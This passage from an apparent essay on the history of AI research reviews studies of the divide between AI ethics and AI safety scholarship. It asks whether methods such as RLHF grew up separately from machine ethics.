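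Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the solutions proposed by ethics and safety researchers and found "perhaps the most striking overlap" in methods for learning human values and preferences. Ethics researchers had developed ways to elicit people's values, and safety researchers had developed IRL and RLHF. Papers that engage seriously with the other field are also far more likely than the rest to discuss reward modelling or moral reasoning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields coexist without engaging with each other, researchers in one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them.

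Other studies point to the same separation. For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research treats racial harm, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examines the language of OpenAI, one of the two companies behind the 2017 paper. When the company's publications mention ethics at all, the word often appears in headings, footnotes or the name of a dataset, and seldom in sustained analysis.

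All of this research starts too late to cover the origins of RLHF. The two conferences from which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers began in 2018, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they leave out the earlier work that shaped both communities. They also measured collaboration rather than influence. Machine ethics is at most a small part of what these studies count as ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues remark that it is not a very large area and that its relation to alignment and AI ethics is unclear.

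The gap between the two fields may also have been narrower before 2017 and widened as they grew. Russell and two colleagues cited *Moral Machines* in 2015, and Abel, MacGlashan and Littman discussed machine ethics and preference learning in a single paper the following year. Still, the recent studies make parallel development easier to believe. Researchers in both fields now study how machines can learn human values, and most of them never mention the other field, even though both are large and well known. In 2011, machine ethics was a small literature written largely by philosophers, and a robotics group in Paris would have had to go looking for it.
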